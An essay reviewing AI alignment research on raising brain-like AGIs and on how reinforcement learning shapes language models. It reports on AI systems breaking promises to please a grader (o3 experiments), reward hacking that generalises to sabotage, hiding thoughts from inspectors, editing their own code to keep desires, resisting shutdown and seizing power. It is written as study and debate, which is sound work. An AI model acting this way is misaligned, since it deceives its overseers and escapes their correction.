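Most of these teaching methods require something of the learner. Splitting a task works only if the learner doesn't forget the first part while it learns the second. It must be able to match the teacher's actions to its own to learn from a demonstration, and it needs language, a good memory and some related knowledge to learn from an explanation.

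Bieger and colleagues tried seven of the methods on small programs that learned to cross a grid or solve a sliding puzzle, and each method sped up learning in at least one case. They offer these results as illustrations, not as proof that the methods generally work. Each program started with a reward for reaching its goal, and the tutor only helped it get there sooner. This kind of teaching makes a learner more capable but doesn't give it better aims.

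In 2017 David Jilk, Randall O'Reilly and two colleagues argued that an AGI modelled on the brain might need drives towards social contact to develop its intelligence, and that the same drives could make it friendlier to people. They would build in these drives first and then raise the machine in a loving family. Jilk's later paper, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, argues that no formula for reward could capture human interests and that a caring upbringing is more promising. But innate drives are also a kind of reward function, which someone would still have to write.

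### A childhood in a simulation

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) proposes raising AGIs inside a computer simulation. They would grow up together in a low-tech world, with magic in place of technology, and would have no concept of a computer or a simulation. Eventually one of them would gain enormous power and have to choose whether to give up its own life to bring all the others back from the dead, or keep the power and let them stay dead. Human judges would score its choice, but the AGIs would never learn that they were being judged. Cannell would also avoid religions that promise rewards in an afterlife, since a believer might behave well only to pass the test.

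He would start each AGI with a selfish drive towards "empowerment", which means keeping as much influence over its future as possible. One way to write this is

E = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's action, S is what it later observes, and I measures how much information, in bits, the action carries about the observation. The maximum is over the ways the agent could choose its actions. A prisoner who can't leave his cell has an empowerment of 0 bits with respect to where he will be, while someone who can reliably walk to any of eight rooms has 3 bits.

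This drive would keep the AGI learning until its world-model contained good models of other agents. Then, during a critical period, simple built-in circuits would find the part of the world-model that represented what others wanted and connect it to the AGI's own goals. From then on, the AGI would work to empower others. Cannell expects the timing to be tricky, because the AGI might not yet understand other people well enough if the switch came too early, and might already be a powerful selfish agent if it came too late.

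Cannell's built-in circuits serve much the same purpose as the detectors Byrnes proposes for human emotions. As a shortcut, Cannell would have engineers find the relevant circuit in one generation of AGIs and build a trimmed copy into the next. He concedes that an AGI devoted to people's empowerment might keep them alive and wealthy while caring too little about their suffering.

The simulation is mainly a way to compare designs. If an AGI sacrificed itself for its village, that would be some evidence that its design produces altruists, but the designers would still have to bring that design into a world with computers, share prices and people who want to misuse it.

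### The lever and the machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AGI, objected in 2008 to the idea that loving parents would be enough. He called this mistake the detached lever fallacy, after a science-fiction story in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through solid rock. They pry off the lever that controls this ability and take it back to their own ship, which can then pass through rock too.

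On Yudkowsky's view, a kind upbringing works on children because evolution built the machinery that responds to it, and it would not work on a mind without that machinery. He compares this to an animal that grows thick fur in cold weather. The animal needs genes for sensing cold, for growing the fur, and for connecting the two, which takes more design than growing thick fur whatever the weather. He argues that programmers would likewise find it easier to make an AI that was simply kind than one that became kind if its parents were loving but fairly strict.

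Children can also produce something quite different from what they are given. Yudkowsky mentions creoles, which emerge when children grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of several languages. The children end up speaking a language with a full grammar, which none of the adults taught them.

One reader replied that responding to one's surroundings does not always take extra design. A program that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply every pair except 6 and 13. Likewise, a general learning rule can produce responses to countless situations without anyone writing them one by one. This is a good answer for knowledge, and language models have since made it more convincing. It is less convincing for motives, because the parents' kindness matters to a reinforcement learner only if the reward function makes it matter.

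### Good parents for machines

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri takes the opposite side, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI's training data and procedure matter more than its hardware and learning algorithm, so researchers should try to be good parents. His main argument is that only a few kinds of mind work well. Image-recognition networks trained separately tend to develop the same curve detectors, and Viteri expects something similar to happen with values, since values are built out of concepts. He thinks that if octopuses had invented today's AI, they would have fairly human values by then, because building a world economy takes cooperation on a huge scale.

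Even so, Viteri doesn't expect this to protect us. He thinks an AI could become powerful before it becomes wise, and might later regret having killed people in its teenage years.

Byrnes replied with three examples of things that would not learn kindness from being raised in a family. The first was a rock. When Viteri said he was talking about AIs, Byrnes suggested a program that wanders around the family home until it finds a chessboard and then plays against itself for ten years, learning a great deal about chess but nothing about kindness. The third was an AI that worked exactly like a sociopath's brain, had a human-like body, and grew up with loving parents and a normal school. Viteri agreed that this AI would turn out to be a sociopath.

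Viteri then narrowed his claim to AIs above some unspecified level of competence. He suggested that competition would favour minds that communicate and cooperate well. Byrnes answered that cruel people can be extremely competent, and gave the example of William Shockley, a brilliant physicist who founded a company, treated people terribly and was a notorious racist.

Viteri and Byrnes disagree partly about where nature ends and nurture begins. Viteri accepts that programmers have to set up how an AI learns from its surroundings, though he thinks they can do so with little intervention. Byrnes counts the reward function as nature. If the parents in Viteri's proposal may supply a reward function that makes people's feelings matter, the two views are closer than they seem. But *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes finding code that would produce good motives towards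 other people as an unsolved problem.

### Twenty years in a week

Byrnes thinks that if somebody solves that problem, raising the machine in a loving family would probably work, but he doubts it would be practical, because people talk so slowly.

Neurons seem to time most of their signals to within about 5 milliseconds, while a computer chip can switch every half a nanosecond, ten million times faster. Even if engineers were ten thousand times worse than the brain at getting many parts to work at once, a brain-like AGI could still think a thousand times faster than a person. At that speed, it could go through 20 years of recorded or simulated experience in about 7.3 days. But conversations with people would still happen at human speed, so unless its designers slowed it down, the machine could do more than half an hour's worth of human thinking during a two-second pause.

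The upbringing could also include 5,000 hours of live conversation, a little under three hours a day for five years. Developers would probably have to repeat the whole childhood many times before they got it right, so the table also gives the time for twenty attempts in a row.

| | One childhood | Twenty childhoods |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years of recorded or simulated experience | 7.3 days | 146 days |
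| 5,000 hours of conversation, one at a time | 208 days | 11.4 years |
| 5,000 hours of conversation, ten at a time | 21 days | 417 days |

These figures assume that people talk to the machine around the clock. In the last row, ten copies of the AGI each talk to a different person for an hour, and then the developers merge what the copies have learned. Byrnes thinks this might teach the AGI nearly as much as ten conversations one after another, especially if the conversations covered different topics. Still, a company that insisted on a family upbringing could fall well behind one that had convinced itself it could skip this step.

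This worry depends heavily on the thousandfold speed-up, which Cannell doubts. He argues that today's chips spend most of their time fetching data from memory, so a brain-sized AGI would probably run at close to human speed. Developers would instead run many copies at once and pool their experience. A hundred copies could together accumulate 20 years of experience in about 73 days, and 5,000 hours of conversation, divided among them, would take each copy only 50 hours and cause little delay.

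Even on Byrnes's assumptions, if merging works well, a hundred conversations at a time would get through five thousand hours in about two days. That is also only about two and a half years' work for one person, which is cheap for anybody who can afford to train an AGI. But extra copies and staff would not help much if the machine needed to know the same few people for years, as a child does.

### Whom to admire on screen

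Byrnes's preferred solution is for the machine to learn mostly from video, which its developers can play a thousand times faster than real time. He suspects that children learn social behaviour mainly by watching people, and that they learn a smaller but necessary part by dealing with people directly. A child who watches can still be active, by guessing what someone will do next or by later practising alone what she saw.

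Another advantage of recorded video is that developers can label it. Parents have little control over whom their child admires and therefore copies. A boy may look up to a violent classmate and find his father embarrassing. Byrnes suggests that developers could mark which people on screen deserve admiration and adjust the valence of those people in the AGI's world-model, so that the AGI would want to be like them.

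One difficulty with this idea is that even admirable people lose their tempers and tell lies, so the developers might need to mark scenes as well as people. Somebody would also have to decide who was admirable, and many viewers would disagree with the choices. And the AGI would keep forming its own opinions, so the valence it assigned to a hero could fall once it had seen more of him.

Video also cannot fully replace conversation if Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, because the people on screen are not thinking about the machine. No brain-like AGI exists to test this on, but a plausible schedule would show the machine years of video in a few days, followed by live conversations with people it had already learned to admire.

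### What adult life does to a childhood

A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its upbringing ended, and Byrnes expects it to outgrow its lessons much as children outgrow their parents' influence. He suggests, as a first approximation, that designers should mostly disregard the childhood. In the long run, the AGI would settle into whatever its reward function favoured in the world where it actually lived.

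A mouse that likes the smell of cheese, to use his example, soon loses interest if the smell stops leading to food. Under the simple learning rule given earlier, with α at 0.01, a value that goes unrewarded halves after 69 experiences. If an AGI lived a thousand times faster than we do and had one such experience per day of its own time, a value it learned in childhood would halve in about 100 minutes. Lessons about people would probably last longer, because it could interact with people only at human speed.

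One reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* thought Byrnes was asking too much of the reward function. The reader argued that character takes decades to form, and that no reward function can guarantee a good AGI any more than gene editing can guarantee another Nelson Mandela. The reward function might be only the starting point for a long course of teaching.

Byrnes agreed that goals depend on both the reward function and upbringing, and that an identical twin of Mandela who lived his whole life among the Yanomami of the Amazon would probably have had quite different goals. But he thinks a bad enough reward function would defeat any upbringing, and that every reward function researchers have published so far is that bad for an AGI. Designers can also change a reward function, but they can't redesign the world the AGI will eventually live in. The twin studies also suggest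 that upbringing has limited influence, at least within the ordinary range of homes.

### Why childhood still counts

Byrnes acknowledges that the first approximation leaves out several things. People who grow up in very different cultures and religions do end up with different ideas of a good life. Each of them might settle into the culture that suited them best if they had unlimited time and experience of every culture, but nobody does. An AGI might also do something irreversible soon after its childhood ended, such as seizing control of a power grid, while it still had the desires it grew up with, even if those desires would have faded a year later.

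The AGI might also preserve its early desires by editing its own code, and its childhood could be far stranger than any human one.

Some lessons last because they prevent the experience that would undo them. A machine that has learned never to lie to its users will not find out how often lying would have benefited it. If the habit fails even once, though, a successful lie might start to undo it. Other lessons last even when experience contradicts them. Someone who is terrified of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones and stay terrified, because the thought of a spider sets off the fear, and the brain then treats the fear as evidence that spiders are frightening. Byrnes considers such cases exceptions, but a designer might want to create a few on purpose.

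Artificial networks sometimes retain early training for a less useful reason, which is that they have become bad at learning. In 2022 Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues overtrained a reinforcement learner on its first 100 steps of experience, and it still performed badly after hundreds of thousands of further steps. Periodically resetting part of the network while keeping its stored experiences gave much better results. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported that standard networks gradually lose their ability to learn when trained on a long series of tasks. A machine with either problem might keep its childhood lessons for this reason, but anyone who built a brain-like AGI would have had to fix both problems first.

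A 2026 experiment by Cameron Tice and colleagues comes closer to testing an upbringing. They trained language models from scratch on text with varying amounts of material about how AIs behave. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AIs reduced the models' rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training narrowed the difference but did not remove it, so early reading can have a lasting effect on a language model. But the later training was fairly short and did not reward the models for unlearning what they had read, so the effect may not last in an agent that keeps learning from reward.

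### When to stop the lessons

If adult life might undo a good upbringing, designers could freeze the AGI's desires when its childhood ends and let only its world-model keep learning. Byrnes thinks freezing the desires might also make the AGI less capable, because it could not turn things it does often into habits as people do, but that careful planning could make up for much of this.

The designers might freeze the wrong lesson. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses a child whose parents punish him for stealing. According to one story psychologists tell, he learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". If his desires then stopped changing, he would keep that mixture. In an AGI, the mixture could depend on which lessons came first, or even on the random numbers used to set up its network. Developers could raise many copies and compare them, but they would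 have to tell the honest ones from those that were good at not getting caught.

Leaving the desires open lets them drift towards loopholes in the reward function, but Byrnes sees a small advantage in that designers can read the function beforehand and try to work out what would score highest.

Byrnes thinks people avoid some of the difficulty by updating different desires under different conditions. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a button. On the first day, pressing it puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect us and saves 100,000 people from HIV. The offers get worse each day. By the tenth, pressing it destroys a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and gets his spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody will ever find out. He would press the button on the first day and refuse on the tenth, but he would expect an AGI whose rewards depended only on visible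 events to learn that harming aliens brings reward.

Part of his explanation is that the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. He also proposes that the brain learns what counts as another person only while it can see, hear or touch someone. It later applies what it has learned to absent people and to aliens, but it can't learn to stop caring about them while they are absent. A designer could copy this rule, so that an AGI's concern for people would change only while it was dealing with them. Long stretches of solitary work then wouldn't weaken that concern, but people could still deliberately corrupt it.

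A reader guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button, and argued that most of us behave well largely because we depend on others and might get caught. Byrnes agreed, and said that if even some people would refuse, that is enough to show such a mind is possible.

Another reader objected to the suggestion that there might be a good compromise between fixing desires early and leaving them open. An AGI could easily have both problems at once, with some bad desires permanently fixed and others still drifting towards loopholes. The same reader doubted that designers would get to choose whether its desires stayed open. Byrnes had pointed out that people often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older, but the reader thought this was because people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. A much more capable mind probably would, and it might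 prevent further changes to its desires before its teachers had finished.

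## How much of language models' advantage would remain?

Suppose a language model and a brain-like AGI know human norms equally well, and a woman writes to each to cancel her late father's phone contract. The language model says it is sorry for her loss because it learned by imitation to answer such letters as people usually do. The brain-like AGI would say so only if its reward function had given it a reason, such as caring how she feels, wanting her to think well of it, or expecting rudeness to have bad consequences for it.

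| | Language model | Brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a known norm affect conduct | Imitative learning, by default | Valence, and so only if keeping the norm leads to something rewarding |
| Which norms it adopts | Nearly all of them at first, along with people's vices | Those its drives favour, such as the norms of people it admires |
| What further training does | Strengthens some learned habits and weakens others | Keeps moving its desires towards whatever brings reward |

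Adopting everything has drawbacks, because the same text also shows people sneering and making threats. In 2023, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Developers have to train such habits out afterwards. A brain-like AGI with something like Approval Reward could be more selective about what it adopts from the start, although it might choose badly.

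The default also affects what people can infer from good behaviour. People can usually assume that a stranger's kindness isn't the first step of a plot, because most people have social instincts. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes accepts much the same inference for today's language models, which learned kindness from the writing of such people. He would not accept it for a brain-like AGI without social drives, because its kindness would show only that it expected to benefit.

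### Counting the head start in bits

Byrnes guesses that imitation explains 99% of the skilled behaviour of current language models. He illustrates this with partly invented figures for a model that has to write a difficult mathematical proof. We can convert his figures into bits, where each bit doubles the chance of success:

gain = log₂(chance after ÷ chance before)

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
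|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 95% of the total. Checkable tasks are ones a program can grade, such as sums with known answers and code that must pass tests.

Byrnes adds that the later stages change a model's internal numbers much less than pretraining does. Training on feedback uses little computing power, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses most of its computing power to generate attempts. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this. In its experiments, keeping only the top 1% of the changes that reinforcement learning had made to a model was enough to recover the improvement in reasoning.

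However, the 95% figure depends heavily on the starting probability. The chance of picking ten particular word pieces in a row at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 is 10⁻⁵⁰. A proof a thousand pieces long would start at 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and pretraining's share would then be above 99.9%. But most of those bits would come from learning to write mathematical English, so even a model that wrote fluent nonsense would have them.

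Measuring in bits also gives every doubling of the success rate equal weight. A model that proves a theorem once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who has to check each attempt by hand, while one that succeeds 30% of the time is very useful. The difference between them is less than nine bits.

The measure is least suited to motives. A model that used to break one promise in ten and now breaks nine in ten has changed by 3.2 bits, slightly less than the gain from feedback training in Byrnes's example. So pretraining could account for nearly all of a model's ability while later training determined whether people could trust it.

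### What reinforcement learning adds to ability

Several studies from 2025 support Byrnes's view that pretraining does most of the work. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. So Byrnes's pretrained model, which almost always fails to write the proof, would probably write it given enough attempts.

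Yang Yue and colleagues made this kind of comparison with real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks did better than the original models when each had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts grew, the original models caught up and then overtook them, in both programming and mathematics. The training apparently made good answers more common without making many new ones possible, and it narrowed the range of things the models tried.

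Two other studies got much of the improvement without reinforcement learning. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du sampled answers from a pretrained model, favouring text to which the model assigned a high probability, and roughly matched the results of reinforcement learning on several tests. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues adjusted a pretrained model's internal activity at about one word piece in eight and closed up to 91% of the performance gap with models trained to reason.

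*Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a blog post its author calls watercooler talk, sums up this kind of research as showing that reinforcement learning changes a model's propensities. That is reassuring about where ability comes from, but much less so about conduct, because honesty is a propensity. A pretrained model can write both the honest answer and the lie, so training can make it dishonest just by changing which one it usually writes.

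The studies may also understate what longer training can do. After long training on unfamiliar puzzles, some models have gone from never solving certain problems, no matter how many attempts they were given, to solving them every time.

In 2026, systems built on language models proved theorems that are even harder to reconcile with Byrnes's 99%. No person had written those proofs, so the systems can't have copied them. Byrnes could reply that each step was something a mathematician might try, and that the systems found the right combination by searching. Suppose a proof has fifty steps and a pretrained model gets each one right once in a hundred attempts. Its chance of writing the whole proof in one go is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if a program can check each step as the model writes it, the model needs only about five thousand attempts in total.

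We cannot tell from a finished proof how much of the credit belongs to imitation and how much to search and training. Still, these systems got beyond what people had written because something selected their attempts for success. Byrnes expects such selection to make language models less trustworthy. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that the leading laboratories have been applying reinforcement learning, which selects for success, to a wider range of tasks and using more computing power for it. Byrnes wrote that his rule of thumb about imitation might stop holding if this training grew enough, and that people should then worry more about language models deceiving them.

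### Working for the grader

Byrnes divides what a pretrained model might do into three kinds of behaviour: nice behaviour that stays nice, treacherous behaviour that is nice until the model could do better by turning nasty, and behaviour that is rude or incoherent. Human text contains little of the treacherous kind, so the model starts with little of it. Training on feedback mostly removes the rude and incoherent behaviour, but it can't change the balance between the other two kinds because they look the same to raters. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, which should favour the treacherous kind.

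*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training teaches a model to prioritize its grader, the automated process that scores its work, over its users and developers. This is normally hard to detect, because a model that tries to do a good job and one that tries to get a good score behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work.

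The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run. The run aimed only at ability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then got a programming job that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

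| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies of the late version could recognise a promise, but they had different beliefs about who rewarded what, and those beliefs largely determined whether they kept their promises. The late version treated promise-keeping much as Kelly's fast driver treats the speed limit, which she obeys only where the police might ticket her.

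Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the models because a model that only read them in its instructions might disbelieve them or suspect a test. They also checked that the later versions weren't just becoming more suggestible. In 14 programming tests, two parties wanted different styles, such as different kinds of quotation mark. The models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, but their responses changed comparatively little when neither party was a grader. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to cheat on tests. This raised its average shift towards the grader's wishes from 33 to 86 percentage points.

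Both sets of documents made the early version break far fewer promises than it had before, probably because they drew its attention to honesty, so the difference between the copies is more informative than either copy's percentage of broken promises. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they were unlike anything OpenAI would release. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. It was one person's course project, but it suggests that the result depends on the model or on how its developers trained it.

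A model that seeks reward need not misbehave. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes seeking reward from cheating to get it. One example is a model that could write a program to pass its tests without doing the job, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. Another is a program that learned to steer a boat in circles to collect points, exploiting its reward without any idea what a reward was. The cautious model is more worrying for anyone who wants internalised norms, because its reason for behaving well disappears when nobody is grading.

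Such models are hard to test. OpenAI reports that by the end of a training run meant to improve ability, some models reasoned about their tests so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether the models thought they were being tested.

### How a habit spreads without being the goal

Training can make a habit more common even when nobody means to reward it, provided that the habit tends to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how traits spread through a population. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward, and nothing else changes, then

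change in z̄ = Cov(r, z) ÷ r̄

where z is 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, r is the answer's reward, a bar means an average, and Cov measures how far trait and reward go together.

Suppose that a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its answers, and that these answers receive an average reward of 0.6 while the others receive 0.5. After one round of training, the share rises to 23%. If the rewards stayed the same, it would reach 91% after twenty rounds. Real training is messier, but the direction seems right. Researchers tracked features of a model's internal activity while it learned to solve school arithmetic problems. Whether a feature initially accompanied correct or incorrect answers was associated with whether it later became stronger or weaker, though the size and course of the change varied.

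Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, sets out a broader framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. The researchers tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning for language models. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. For example, working out what the grader will reward helps on nearly every task, while a trick for passing one kind of programming test helps only on that kind. A much simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar conclusion.

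Human text still matters because it helps determine which habits a model has when this training begins. If the model in the example had at first thought about its grader in only 1% of its answers, the share after twenty rounds would be 28% instead of 91%. The research group Geodesic is studying this starting point for the same reason. In its simple simulations, common behaviours tend to become more common, so a model that starts out decent might stay decent if decent answers also score well. But a better start only delays a habit that keeps scoring higher than the alternatives. In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking still takes over when it is made rarer at the start, if the training is varied enough.

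A brain-like AGI would have no comparable stock of decent habits at the start.

### Two ways to do something impressive

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a February 2026 essay, Byrnes argues that this is where any sufficiently powerful AI will end up. He says an AI that founded companies or invented new sciences would need some way of choosing its actions, since random actions would never achieve such things. He knows of only two methods that could work. The AI could copy what skilled people do, or it could want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism.

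An AI that learns by copying people picks up much of their decency, but one that searches for whatever works does not, unless its designers add something. Byrnes calls algorithms that search this way "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn mild aims into extreme ones. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug people, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

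He then argues that imitation can't produce superintelligence, because it can't take an AI far enough beyond what people have already done. He thinks either language models will stay imitators and some other kind of AI will overtake them, or developers will turn them into consequentialists. In both cases, he expects the AI to be ruthless by default.

Several readers thought he had left out an obvious third possibility, a consequentialist that began as an imitation of people. Humans pursue goals well enough to have built a civilisation, and most aren't sociopaths. If a language model learned human goals along with human skills, reinforcement learning might make it better at pursuing those goals without replacing them.

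Byrnes answered by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop new sciences, as humanity did, they would have to keep learning, and he thinks they would have to choose which new ideas to keep by whether those ideas work. Over the centuries, human text would account for a shrinking share of what they had learned. For example, if each century added as much training material as the models started with, human text would make up about 9% of the total after ten centuries.

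One reader replied that developers could keep training the models' character throughout. If a tenth of all new training were character training, its share of the total would never fall below a tenth. The models would also interpret new experiences through their existing values, as people do, and set goals that fit those values. This reader thought it more than 50% likely that such methods would produce AIs that stay nice, but was less confident about superintelligence.

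Even if character training keeps its share of training, a habit that earns slightly more reward in the other nine-tenths could still spread, as the example of the grader shows. There is some evidence that character training helps, though. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews experiments on whether models that learn to cheat at programming go on to behave badly in other ways. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to cheat led to sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Varied safety training reduced the problem, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. When researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work on open models, the models reliably learned to cheat, but their wider misconduct was less consistent.

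Permission to cheat plausibly helps because the model has learned from human text what sort of person cheats, and takes on the rest of that character when it cheats without permission. If so, a language model's norms remain connected to one another as a person's are, even while training damages some of them. A brain-like AGI without social drives might cheat at programming without drawing any conclusion about its own character.

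Another reader doubted that ruthlessness would benefit an AI, arguing that pretending to care about friends while exploiting them is hard work and that people usually see through it. Developers would find it even easier to detect, the reader added, since they could inspect an AI's thoughts and rerun situations to see what it did. Byrnes replied that keeping two stories straight is easy, and that people do it whenever they discuss a television show's plot and then its actors. He argued that lying tires most people because it upsets them, and that it wouldn't upset a machine with no social instincts. He also expects that training an AI to pass inspections of its thoughts would teach it to hide them.

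Asked what would change his mind, Byrnes gave three results that would at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if developers skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and got an AI that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if they did so much of this reinforcement learning that a model's written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and it still wasn't ruthless. The third result would be a well-behaved model that could do things its pretrained version had only a minuscule chance of doing, perhaps 10⁻¹⁰⁰, even with clever sampling. The proofs of 2026 may not meet this last condition, because a search that checked each step could count as clever sampling.

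Byrnes's argument is stronger for brain-like AGI than for language models. A brain-like AGI without social drives would have no human goals for later training to preserve. For language models, whether human goals survive later training depends on what developers reward and how much they do to maintain the model's character, and experiments so far have had mixed results. Byrnes's own view has hardly changed, and in the December 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research* he wrote that he was still working on essentially the same threat as in 2019.

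### Does a safe machine need human motives?

The advantage would matter less if an AI could be safe without having anything like human motives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that it could, in an essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect today's methods to produce AIs with a complicated mix of strange drives, and expect catastrophe once those AIs are powerful enough to act on them.

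Carlsmith grants that the drives may well be strange, and that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with enormous power would probably leave a world that people found worthless. But he thinks developers should avoid building that kind of AI and aim for one that follows instructions safely. Such an AI mainly needs to reject what he calls rogue options, such as resisting being switched off or seizing power. It could reject them because of what they are, much as an honest person turns down a bribe without working out what it would buy.

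That kind of refusal doesn't have to rest on human feelings. Carlsmith compares it to software that recognises cats in photographs. Such software makes mistakes no person would make, and specially altered pictures can fool it, but it may still be reliable enough for its job. Likewise, an AI's reasons for refusing could be quite alien, so long as it refused whenever a dangerous option was actually open to it.

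In his framework, whether an AI goes rogue depends on how content it is with the best permitted option, how averse it is to the rogue options, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power it would gain. An AI with modest ambitions and a strong aversion to rogue behaviour could be safe even if it didn't love anybody.

This lowers the standard for a brain-like AGI as well. Its designers might not need to reproduce sympathy and pride in full, but they would still have to make the aversion motivate the AGI. Byrnes couldn't see how to find and edit thoughts about the AGI's own conduct in a world-model, and "I am resisting being switched off" is such a thought. If the aversion came from rewards, his usual worry would also apply, that the AGI would learn to dislike getting caught.

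Carlsmith is more hopeful about language models partly because they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers begin to shape their motives, so the motives can form around those concepts. Evolution could not make early humans want genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it. A brain-like AGI that read widely while young would also acquire the concepts early, but it would lack the language model's existing tendency to act on them, which feedback training strengthens.

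Carlsmith acknowledges weaknesses in his case. An AI that wouldn't take a forbidden route might look for the nearest route that nobody had forbidden. Strange motives would also make it harder to predict how an AI would behave in a new situation. He calls it extremely dangerous to depend on AIs that are smarter than people and have alien drives, and he wants any period in which we have to do so to be short. So human-like motives still have some value on his view, because people have a lot of practice predicting them.

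### Where the remaining difference matters

For most everyday norms, the difference between language models and a brain-like AGI would probably be small, because the AGI would gain little by breaking such norms and its designers could easily reward it for keeping them.

The language model's advantage is greatest where following a norm requires a sacrifice and nobody is checking. The model has at least learned from people who often kept their promises in such cases, while a brain-like AGI without suitable drives would have no inclination to keep its own. Safety depends on these cases, so the remaining advantage matters a great deal for when people could trust the machine, even though it covers few norms.

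Unfortunately, reinforcement learning seems most likely to erode the advantage in these same cases. The late version of o3 had read as much about promises as the early one, yet it broke 87% of its promises when it believed that its grader would approve. Before most of this evidence appeared, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, took a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned, meaning that they largely want what their developers intend, but was still very worried about future ones.

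A brain-like AGI could eventually be better than a language model at staying decent as it learns. A language model gets its decency from text it reads before the rest of its training, so developers have to protect that decency or keep adding to it. A reward function that made honesty and other people's welfare rewarding would keep supporting those motives for as long as the AGI kept learning. But nobody has yet written such a reward function, whereas developers of language models already have the text.
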